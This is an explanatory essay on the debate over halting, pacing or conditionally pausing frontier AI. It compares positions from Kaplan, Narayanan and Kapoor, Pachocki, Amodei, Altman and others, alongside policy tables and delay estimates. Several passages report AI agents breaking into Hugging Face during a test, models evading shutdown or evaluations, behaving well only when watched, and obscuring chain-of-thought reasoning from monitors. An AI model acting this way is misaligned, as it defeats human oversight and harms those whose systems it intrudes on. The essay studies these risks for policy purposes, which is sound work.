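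Kaplan, by contrast, thinks a ban on superintelligence would be both unworkable and harmful. He argues that no test separates research that leads to superintelligence from other AI research, so a government would have to stop all of it and withdraw the leading systems already on sale, and people would lose the benefits of those systems. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and Kaplan expects self-driving vehicles to reduce the economic and social toll by 80 to 90 percent. The same AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. The car example depends on his claim about enforcement, because self-driving cars don't need superintelligence and a ban that governments could limit to superintelligence would still allow them.

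### Plans that nobody owns

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford, wrote *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They argue that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. The usual fear, they write, is of a machine intelligent enough to take over the world but so literal-minded that it would ruin the world to carry out a harmless request.

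A chess engine pursues its goal literally, even when a game is pointless. Nobody has ever suspected one of going rogue, because its goal never changes and every situation it handles is a legal position on a board. An AI that could act anywhere would have to cope with situations its makers never foresaw. When people's plans keep failing, they can ask whether the obstacle is technical or the plan itself makes no sense. Archer and Suhendra think that this questioning is what makes a plan someone's own, and makes that person responsible for it. A truly general intelligence would also question its plans, so it would query an absurd command before acting on it.

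In their view, language models can't. They call the models "plot extenders" because a model continues a story that earlier text began and has no way of finding the story absurd. Giving it a body or tools that act on the physical world would not by itself change this.

Suppose a customer reopens her complaint for the fourth time because her refrigerator still doesn't work. A clerk might start to question the point of closing requests, but if Archer and Suhendra are right, the office assistant that learned to close requests would only look for a quicker way to close this one.

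They therefore deny that AI has a will. Unlike Kaplan, they don't conclude that unintended aims are merely bugs. They think that language models still pose real risks, and that the fear of rogue AI conceals those risks.

### Dangerous without a will

Even if no AI ever has a will, one could still close a customer's complaint without getting their broken refrigerator fixed. How dangerous a system is depends on the outcome it steers towards, how good it is at getting there, and whether people can stop it, not on whether it can reflect on its aims. A flood has no will either, but it does not look for a way to open a closed gate, whereas a system that pursues an outcome may try one route after another until something works.

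Observers can therefore look for the danger without settling philosophical questions about a system's inner life. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists warning signs for policymakers and researchers, including pursuing unintended goals that succeeded in training but fail in new situations, getting around shutdown mechanisms to continue a task, and changing behaviour to evade an evaluation. On its five-level scale, level 0 means that nobody has observed any such sign, level 1 means that signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use.

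This reply refutes Kaplan's argument. The program that learned to collect shields kept all its skill at finding things and used it to find the wrong thing, whereas most bugs make a program worse at everything it does, so that it crashes or prints the wrong total. Kaplan may call that a bug, but it is all premise 1 requires. His example also supports the other side. By his account, the OpenAI model broke into another company to do well on a test. Instrumental convergence predicts unwanted steps like this towards a goal the machine already has, not an escape to enjoy its freedom. It is also not much comfort that a machine waits for instructions, since its owners built it in order to give it instructions.

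Archer and Suhendra may well be right that AI has no will, but this offers little reassurance, because a model that can't recognise that its plan has become absurd won't stop. Only their other claim, that a truly general intelligence would pause and ask, could be reassuring. But an AI could become very good at breaking into computers long before it was general in their sense, and they describe current models as increasingly capable yet unable to reflect. An AI could also understand a command without caring about it, just as a swindler may know exactly what a victim wants and not care.

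One part of their argument does survive. If a model can't take responsibility for its plans, then people have to.

### Who answers for what an AI does

Days after the 2023 letter called for a pause, four researchers objected to its warnings about "powerful digital minds". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained that such talk of agency lets companies avoid responsibility. They wrote: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." In the 2021 paper that the title refers to, they had warned that exaggerated, humanlike descriptions of language models make people think there is a sentient being behind the text. As a result, they argued, people trust the text too much and blame the wrong party when it does harm.

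They were concerned about harms that were already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic text and images were spreading, and a few people were gaining more power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

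*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) extends the complaint to the words used to describe this year's incidents. When a language model invents a court case, companies and newspapers say that it hallucinated. Sinha follows the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in calling this a category mistake. The model predicts plausible text in the same way whether the result is true or false, but the word suggests that it normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it. Sinha objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" on the same grounds, and thinks they misdirect public concern and derail the law. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2023 piece with three others, goes further in a January 2026 article on the history of the term "artificial intelligence", arguing that it was a marketing term from the beginning and still lumps together chess programs, translation software and systems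 that predict the shapes of proteins.

Companies may also profit from the fear. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) argues that predictions of catastrophe inspire awe that attracts funding, and sees the current alarm as part of a pattern that industry leaders have encouraged for years.

A company whose product has just broken into somebody's computers has reason to prefer the word "rogue" to "negligent". But this complaint is about blame, and a warning can be true even if it profits the person who gives it. Calling a system an agent also doesn't excuse its makers. Owners are responsible for what their dogs do, even though dogs have aims. If a vendor scored the office assistant on how many requests it closed, an accurate account of the aim it acquired would help a court find the vendor's mistake.

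People can also avoid responsibility for what an AI does without claiming that it is an agent. Another reader of Persuasion imagined an AI that never "wakes up" but works inside an army or a border force. The engineers say they only built it, the officials say they relied on technical assessments, and the operators say they followed orders. This is a strong reason for liability rules, whether or not one supports a halt.

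### Control as ordinary engineering

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the argument that survives the reply. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI systems can act against the intentions of their builders or users, so their case doesn't depend on whether AI has a will. They dispute premises 3, 4 and 5: that AI will be able to act despite us, that no milder measure will suffice, and that the risk outweighs the losses from a halt.

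*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that in an ideal world the original essay would have been called simply "AI as Technology".

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become ever more capable, but they argue that capability leads to a loss of control only if it first gives AI systems power. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent this, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on preventing AI systems from gaining power.

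Engineers already know many ways to do this, and several could work for the office assistant. The firm could let it read calendars but not delete emails, giving it only the access its job requires, and could make every closed complaint easy to reopen. A circuit breaker could stop the assistant if it suddenly closed twice as many requests as usual, and an auditor could telephone a sample of customers each week. None of this requires a person to approve every reply. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring this would usually lead the person to approve replies without really checking them.

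They also expect organisations to be slow to trust AI with anything important. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know early enough for a prediction to help. Even safe and useful technologies spread slowly. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but by one estimate they used it for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

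This slowness is central to their answer to the best-known story about misaligned AI, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, and nobody would trust it with a factory. They argue similarly that systems trained to maximise a single score, like the boat-racing program that circled for points, are notorious for such behaviour but would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

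Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable system might behave acceptably while getting the paperclips because it had detected that people were watching. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. If the deception goes unnoticed, the system still has to get past the defences of the banks, power grids and laboratories it would need.

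Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on any single test being reliable, but it does depend on the layers of defence not all failing together. That is much more plausible for a system somewhat better than people at deception than for the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a superintelligence will ever exist, because they compare AI with people who have AI to help them rather than with people working alone.

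*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes their claim that keeping control requires no technical breakthroughs, and objects that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. But it concedes that their policy may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is abnormally dangerous in an enemy's hands, its author argues, Western countries can't safely slow down work on their own defences.

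### Resilience, and what drastic measures could cost

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could tell us whether it is. An asteroid posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and then settled the question with more observations, which nobody can do for the chance of a nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor also refuse to multiply probabilities the way Carlsmith did, because there is no record of similar cases or precise model from which to derive the numbers.

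A government that can't estimate the odds can still ask how each policy would turn out if its assumptions were wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* leads to roughly this comparison:

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Competition between developers, and powerful models that anyone can download | Helps defenders and spreads power | Could make the AI harder to control |
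| Limits on who may build powerful AI | Concentrates power in a few companies | Might contain the AI |

Narayanan and Kapoor reject limits on who may build powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that if everyone relied on a few models, a flaw in one would expose all its users at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A single theft of a model's weights could defeat the policy, and fewer researchers would have the access they need for safety work. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

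*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, proposes relying on resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. It suggests that companies selling synthetic biology materials screen their orders, which makes a biological attack harder whoever plans it. It also suggests that governments pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. A hospital with good security is better protected against both a criminal and an AI that nobody directed, so its managers don't have to decide which to expect.

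The same essay describes three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A full halt would act on harm that hasn't happened and restrict developers who have hurt nobody, though it need not bypass the normal process if legislatures ratified it as a treaty. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. This precedent is more relevant to misuse than to loss of control, because encryption has no goals of its own.

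One drawback of resilience is that it needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for its skill at this. They suspect that drastic measures appeal to people partly because a president acting alone can order them. Their case also allows for strict laws. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend recent writing, points out that their argument gives no reason to oppose laws addressing present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

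Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure how far AI can automate AI research. But they still think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and say resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

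The quadrant in the title comes from a chart that sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles in its way. Many heads of AI companies see the power but overlook the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues think the same is true of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the growth of capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. Other people see the obstacles but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the obstacles seriously. For example, if AI finds new drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years, so they would ask how regulators could speed up the trials safely.

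### Harm before release

The slow spread of a technology protects people only from dangers that come with its use. An AI system that breaks out of a laboratory during a test can cause harm before hospitals and factories adopt it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

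These are serious concessions. If controlling AI is ordinary engineering, it is open to ordinary negligence, and supporters of a halt can reasonably ask why companies that neglected known precautions with today's systems would do better with stronger ones. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They also find some support for their view in the fact that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and the public learned of the misbehaviour while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm. That is evidence for the middle period that Barnett and colleagues expect, but it can't show how long the period will last.

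Kapoor and Narayanan now describe control as an unsolved problem that needs investment, rather than something companies will provide by themselves. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they call a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase they take from Amodei's call to slow down.

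## The case for slowing down under conditions instead of stopping

The call to "pace the frontier" came from people who help run the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Several accept premise 1, that advanced AI will have goals of its own, and consider the danger great enough to slow down for, but they still want development to continue. They dispute premises 4 and 5 because they think milder measures can work in time if everyone adopts them, and that the losses from a halt would be too great.

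### Agents with their own objectives

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, states premise 1 as plainly as any supporter of a halt. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) warns readers who think of AI as a tool that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives". He expects these agents to get people's help through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. This could begin with a criminal who trains a capable agent to do harm. Pachocki thinks such an agent would probably go further than the criminal intended, so it would be hard to say where misuse ended and misalignment began.

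Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Pachocki describes AI as grown more than designed, and he calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He distinguishes goal alignment, which means that a system tries to do the task people set it, from value alignment, which means that it acts on decent principles even when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. An office assistant with goal alignment would close customers' requests when asked to, and value alignment would also make it refuse to hide a complaint that its instructions didn't mention. Pachocki considers value alignment the long-term problem, and says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a system's values will carry over to situations unlike its training.

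OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. That is a sensible answer to MIRI's fear that penalties would lead models to hide dangerous reasoning. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other programs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it out.

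Pachocki nevertheless gives two reasons to continue. The stronger, in his view, is that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect computer systems from other AI and to invent new defences. The other is that safety research has advanced along with AI in general. Researchers could not read a model's chain of thought until there were models that produced one, so halting capability research would also delay some of the work that might make AI safe.

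The argument from defence has a weakness, because a model that can find every hole in a bank's security might itself be stolen or escape, so each new defender adds to what the others must defend against. Pachocki does not think the argument justifies going at full speed. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up as fast as possible for much longer. He hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until there are shared "safety bars", requirements that every developer must meet before continuing. Yet he also says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

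### Why Amodei would not stop

Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagrees with supporters of a halt about the nature of the risk. In his November essay, he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

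The invented numbers used earlier to combine the premises can show why this matters. They gave a danger of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38. On Amodei's view, the last two figures describe how people build AI and can change. Suppose that better training cuts the chance of conflicting goals from 0.7 to 0.2, and better security cuts the chance that AI can act on them from 0.6 to 0.2:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036

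The danger falls by about 90%, even though AI is as likely as before to have its own goals. The calculation assumes that developers know how to achieve such reductions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and wants far more caution, objects that Amodei asserts that they do without arguing for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that good practice solves most problems with today's systems but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence.

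Careful companies also can't bring the danger down by themselves. If four companies each have a 0.036 risk of losing control of their AI, a fifth still has a 0.378 risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is about 0.46. Amodei accepts this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

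Amodei calls a pause undesirable or infeasible because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has also promised to stop if Anthropic comes to think safe AI is impossible, which makes the company's strategy a kind of conditional pause. But the condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't check.

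Anthropic's founders hoped to start what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practice.

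In June 2026, Amodei wanted the American government to require tests for loss of control and other dangers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he wanted to slow development itself, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He now thinks that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment. He says researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from current models, unlike those of 2023.

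His September essay sets out three steps, which need not follow in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
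3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the proposal, says that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

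1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and makes serious incidents public.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
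3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier company to grant the access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it may help to improve later models. An agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks the training or use of models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

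The power to block training and internal use addresses the weakness that Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their view, which is that an AI system can do harm before its release. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states may exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, he would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, deny China remote use of data centres, and protect companies' model weights and research secrets.

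The fourth principle's waiting period gives people time to examine each model before it influences another. Amodei does not object to AI companies using AI to write code that filters data or to make their chips work more efficiently, as they have for years. He fears that a model will build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that the successor will build the next. If AI does acquire goals of its own, the waiting period is an important time to look for them, because a model that designs its successor might pass them on.

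Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future ones more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work. The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November until at least January. According to Parekh, it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

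### Limits even for an obedient AI

Amodei published his principles on 30 November. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed their own limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A laboratory would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passed each successive level. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved or people became more capable.

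Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This reason for a limit does not depend on premise 1. A city's water, power and hospitals could depend on decisions by a system whose goals exactly match the citizens'. If none of the citizens could follow its reasoning, they couldn't tell when it had made a mistake, and might not know how to run the city without it.

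Any such limit requires a way to measure intelligence. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave equal probability to eight possible next words would score 8, and one that did so for two words would score 2. Perplexity gives companies a single number to compare, but it measures prediction, and the danger in premise 3 comes from what AI can do. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had much more training in breaking into computers or worked in a team of a thousand copies.

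The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that a limit gives no permanent assurance if its makers can keep raising it. Whether it restrains anyone in the meantime depends on how hard it is to show that safeguards are sufficient, and on who judges.

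### How a conditional pause works

A conditional pause has four parts: an event that triggers it, a test, someone who decides, and a condition for lifting it. The proposals define these parts differently.

| Proposal | Trigger | Test | Who decides | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's safety bars | A developer wants to scale up further | Is there enough confidence in safety? | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | Meeting the shared requirements |
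| Amodei's waiting period | A company trains a much more capable model | None | The law sets the wait and an agency may extend it | The end of the wait |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model reaches a set capability | Have safety and security improved to match? | The government | Matching improvements |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A laboratory wants to pass the next level | Are the safeguards sufficient? | Laboratories agree on shared standards | Demonstrating the safeguards |

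The waiting period is the simplest to enforce, because nobody has to judge whether the model is safe. For the same reason, it ends on schedule even if the evaluators have understood nothing, unless the agency extends it. The other proposals require evidence of safety, so they depend on the quality of the tests that supply it.

Suppose an agency gives each new model three tests, and each test on its own misses one dangerous model in ten. If the misses are independent, only one dangerous model in a thousand will pass all three. But if a model that can detect one test can detect them all, one in ten will pass, and the second and third tests add nothing. Embedded evaluators offer some protection against this because they can watch how a company trains a model as well as how the model behaves in tests.

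The choice of judge matters as much. A company knows its own model best, but loses money by stopping. Lifland, who speaks for the AI Futures Project, expects the judgements to be disputed whoever makes them, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still supports letting governments block training and release, since he trusts companies even less to weigh their profits against public safety. But for now he would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because that requires counting chips, not understanding a model or judging its safety.

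The effect of a conditional pause depends on the evidence required to lift it. The pause becomes a halt if developers must prove that a system is safe and nobody knows how to prove it, but only a delay if decision-makers accept weak evidence so that work can resume. People who agree that AI development should pause "until it is safe" may therefore want very different policies.

ControlAI, the organisation Miotti runs, argues that plans like this restrict the wrong stage of development. This objection is strongest against the waiting period, which begins after a company has trained the model, so a model capable of escaping or deceiving its examiners could do so during the wait. Release tests come even later. The objection is weaker against Amodei's second and fifth principles, under which a government could block training. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so officials would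 have to forecast its abilities from earlier models, which supporters of a ban say nobody can do reliably.

### Having the means to slow down

A government cannot order a slowdown, even after a clear warning, without the means to carry it out. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the time that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code.

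The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. Its signers ask the American government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so, and the AI training company SmarterX later counted more than 1,300. The signers include Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, head of the company Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. In its endorsement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it.

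The statement calls for a way to slow AI development but leaves open when to use it. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that Dean Ball, a signer, says most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". On this reading, many of them would limit a future acceleration without reducing the current speed, and their signatures should not be taken as support for a halt.

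The philosopher William MacAskill also wants the option to slow down and rejects the case for an immediate halt. He takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, but in a September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he found its arguments weak. In particular, he thought Yudkowsky and Soares confuse imperfect AI goals with catastrophic ones. He considered a worldwide shutdown very unlikely, and possibly harmful if governments handled it badly. Stopping the leading developers would let others catch up, so more developers would be racing if work resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also feared that demanding a shutdown would distract people from technical and political measures already within reach.

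MacAskill accepts that AI may have unintended goals, and his argument depends on when a pause does the most good. A year of delay is worth more when researchers can study dangerous tendencies directly than when they can only guess at them. But a pause saved for later may come too late. Joseph Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats the ability to hold back capabilities as one of three factors in developing AI safely, along with safety progress and risk evaluation. He had earlier written mostly about safety research, but he devotes *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* to this kind of restraint.

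### How much time the measures would buy

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland and his colleagues put his proposals into their mathematical model of how AI might automate AI research. They estimated that the six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. The delay affects one training run, while the rest of the company's research continues.

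Waiting periods have a larger effect. Lifland generously assumed that a wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
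|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait gains so little time because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent evidence, and Lifland stresses that his are uncertain. Still, a 60-day wait would have to be several times more effective than estimated to gain Amodei even one year.

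The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop, does a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. With a 14-day wait for each generation, Anthropic's experiment would delay that AI by 84 days. His figure is higher than Gould and Bostock's 37 days because he assumes no progress during the waits. Häggström compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 is closer, and that the driver should stop the car.

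The comparison to driving in fog works only if stopping is safe and the danger won't become clearer along the way. Amodei rejects both assumptions because he thinks that others would keep developing AI and that researchers learn where the dangers are by studying more capable models. He also calls the 14-day wait only a small first step, and Lifland considers it useful practice. Counting only the days of delay leaves out part of Amodei's plan, which is to move staff from capabilities to alignment so that more safety work can get done each day.

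Lifland's deeper disagreement is about how much safety work remains. He does not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help, and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he believes domestic rules can't be enough. If he is right, the plan fails even if every company obeys it. But if alignment needs only another year or two, a longer waiting period combined with the other principles might be enough, and a halt would give up a great deal for little extra safety.

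### The interests of the companies

Amodei and Altman are proposing rules for an industry in which their companies are among the leaders. Scientific American noted in June that Anthropic's call for a way to pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Some sceptics in that article saw the call as a business strategy of attracting regulators to the frontier while racing towards it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the November essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not see the announcement as a threat to the business, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

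David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that competitors can't afford to follow. The plan would leave small developers alone, let states pass stricter laws, and keep companies open to lawsuits, all of which count against the charge. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face all five requirements at once, and a limit on the speed of progress could help the leading companies stay ahead. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

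David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, makes the opposite objection, that Amodei asks for too little compulsion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns can't be reconciled with his financial interests. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties, and the evaluators Anthropic invited in were not backed by such penalties.

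The November principles partly meet this objection, since they would make access compulsory and let the government block a model. Until such a law passes, the companies' restraint is voluntary. Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait on its own, but wants the 60-to-90-day wait to come from a law that also binds its competitors. Häggström thinks a company that risks destroying the world should delay unconditionally, whatever its rivals do.

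## The case for banning autonomous agents, not AI

Pacing and conditional pauses apply to all frontier AI, whether it acts by itself or only answers questions. Some researchers argue instead that if the danger comes from systems that pursue goals, developers should stop building those systems but can keep building others. They dispute premise 4, that no milder measure will suffice in time, because they think powerful AI that doesn't act by itself could supply much of what people want from AI.

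The idea goes back to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with plans and instead described separate AI services. Each would do a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and then stop. Some would develop new services. Together they could do whatever people might want from a superintelligent agent, though none would need long-term goals. Drexler was describing how AI could develop, but companies have since put much of their effort into general-purpose agents, so people who prefer his picture now have to argue for it as a policy.

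### Where to draw the line

Margaret Mitchell was one of the four researchers who objected in 2023 to warnings about "digital minds". Two years later she and three colleagues at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's model later broke into, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They sort systems into five levels by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. The office assistant could work at any of them:

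| Level | What the model controls | The office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Summarises a complaint for a clerk |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends the complaint to billing or to repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool the program uses, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Works on the complaint until it counts it as settled |
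| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, by writing and running new code | Writes and runs a program that closes old complaints in bulk |

Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risk to people rises with every level of autonomy, because people give up more control. They note that in 1980 American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. Their argument doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own, since an error can do great harm if nobody can catch it. They oppose building systems at the highest level but would keep those that leave people some control.

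This scale ranks programs by how they work, not by how much damage they could do. An agent that writes and runs ten lines of code to rename some files is at the top level, while one that can move a bank's money step by step is one level lower.

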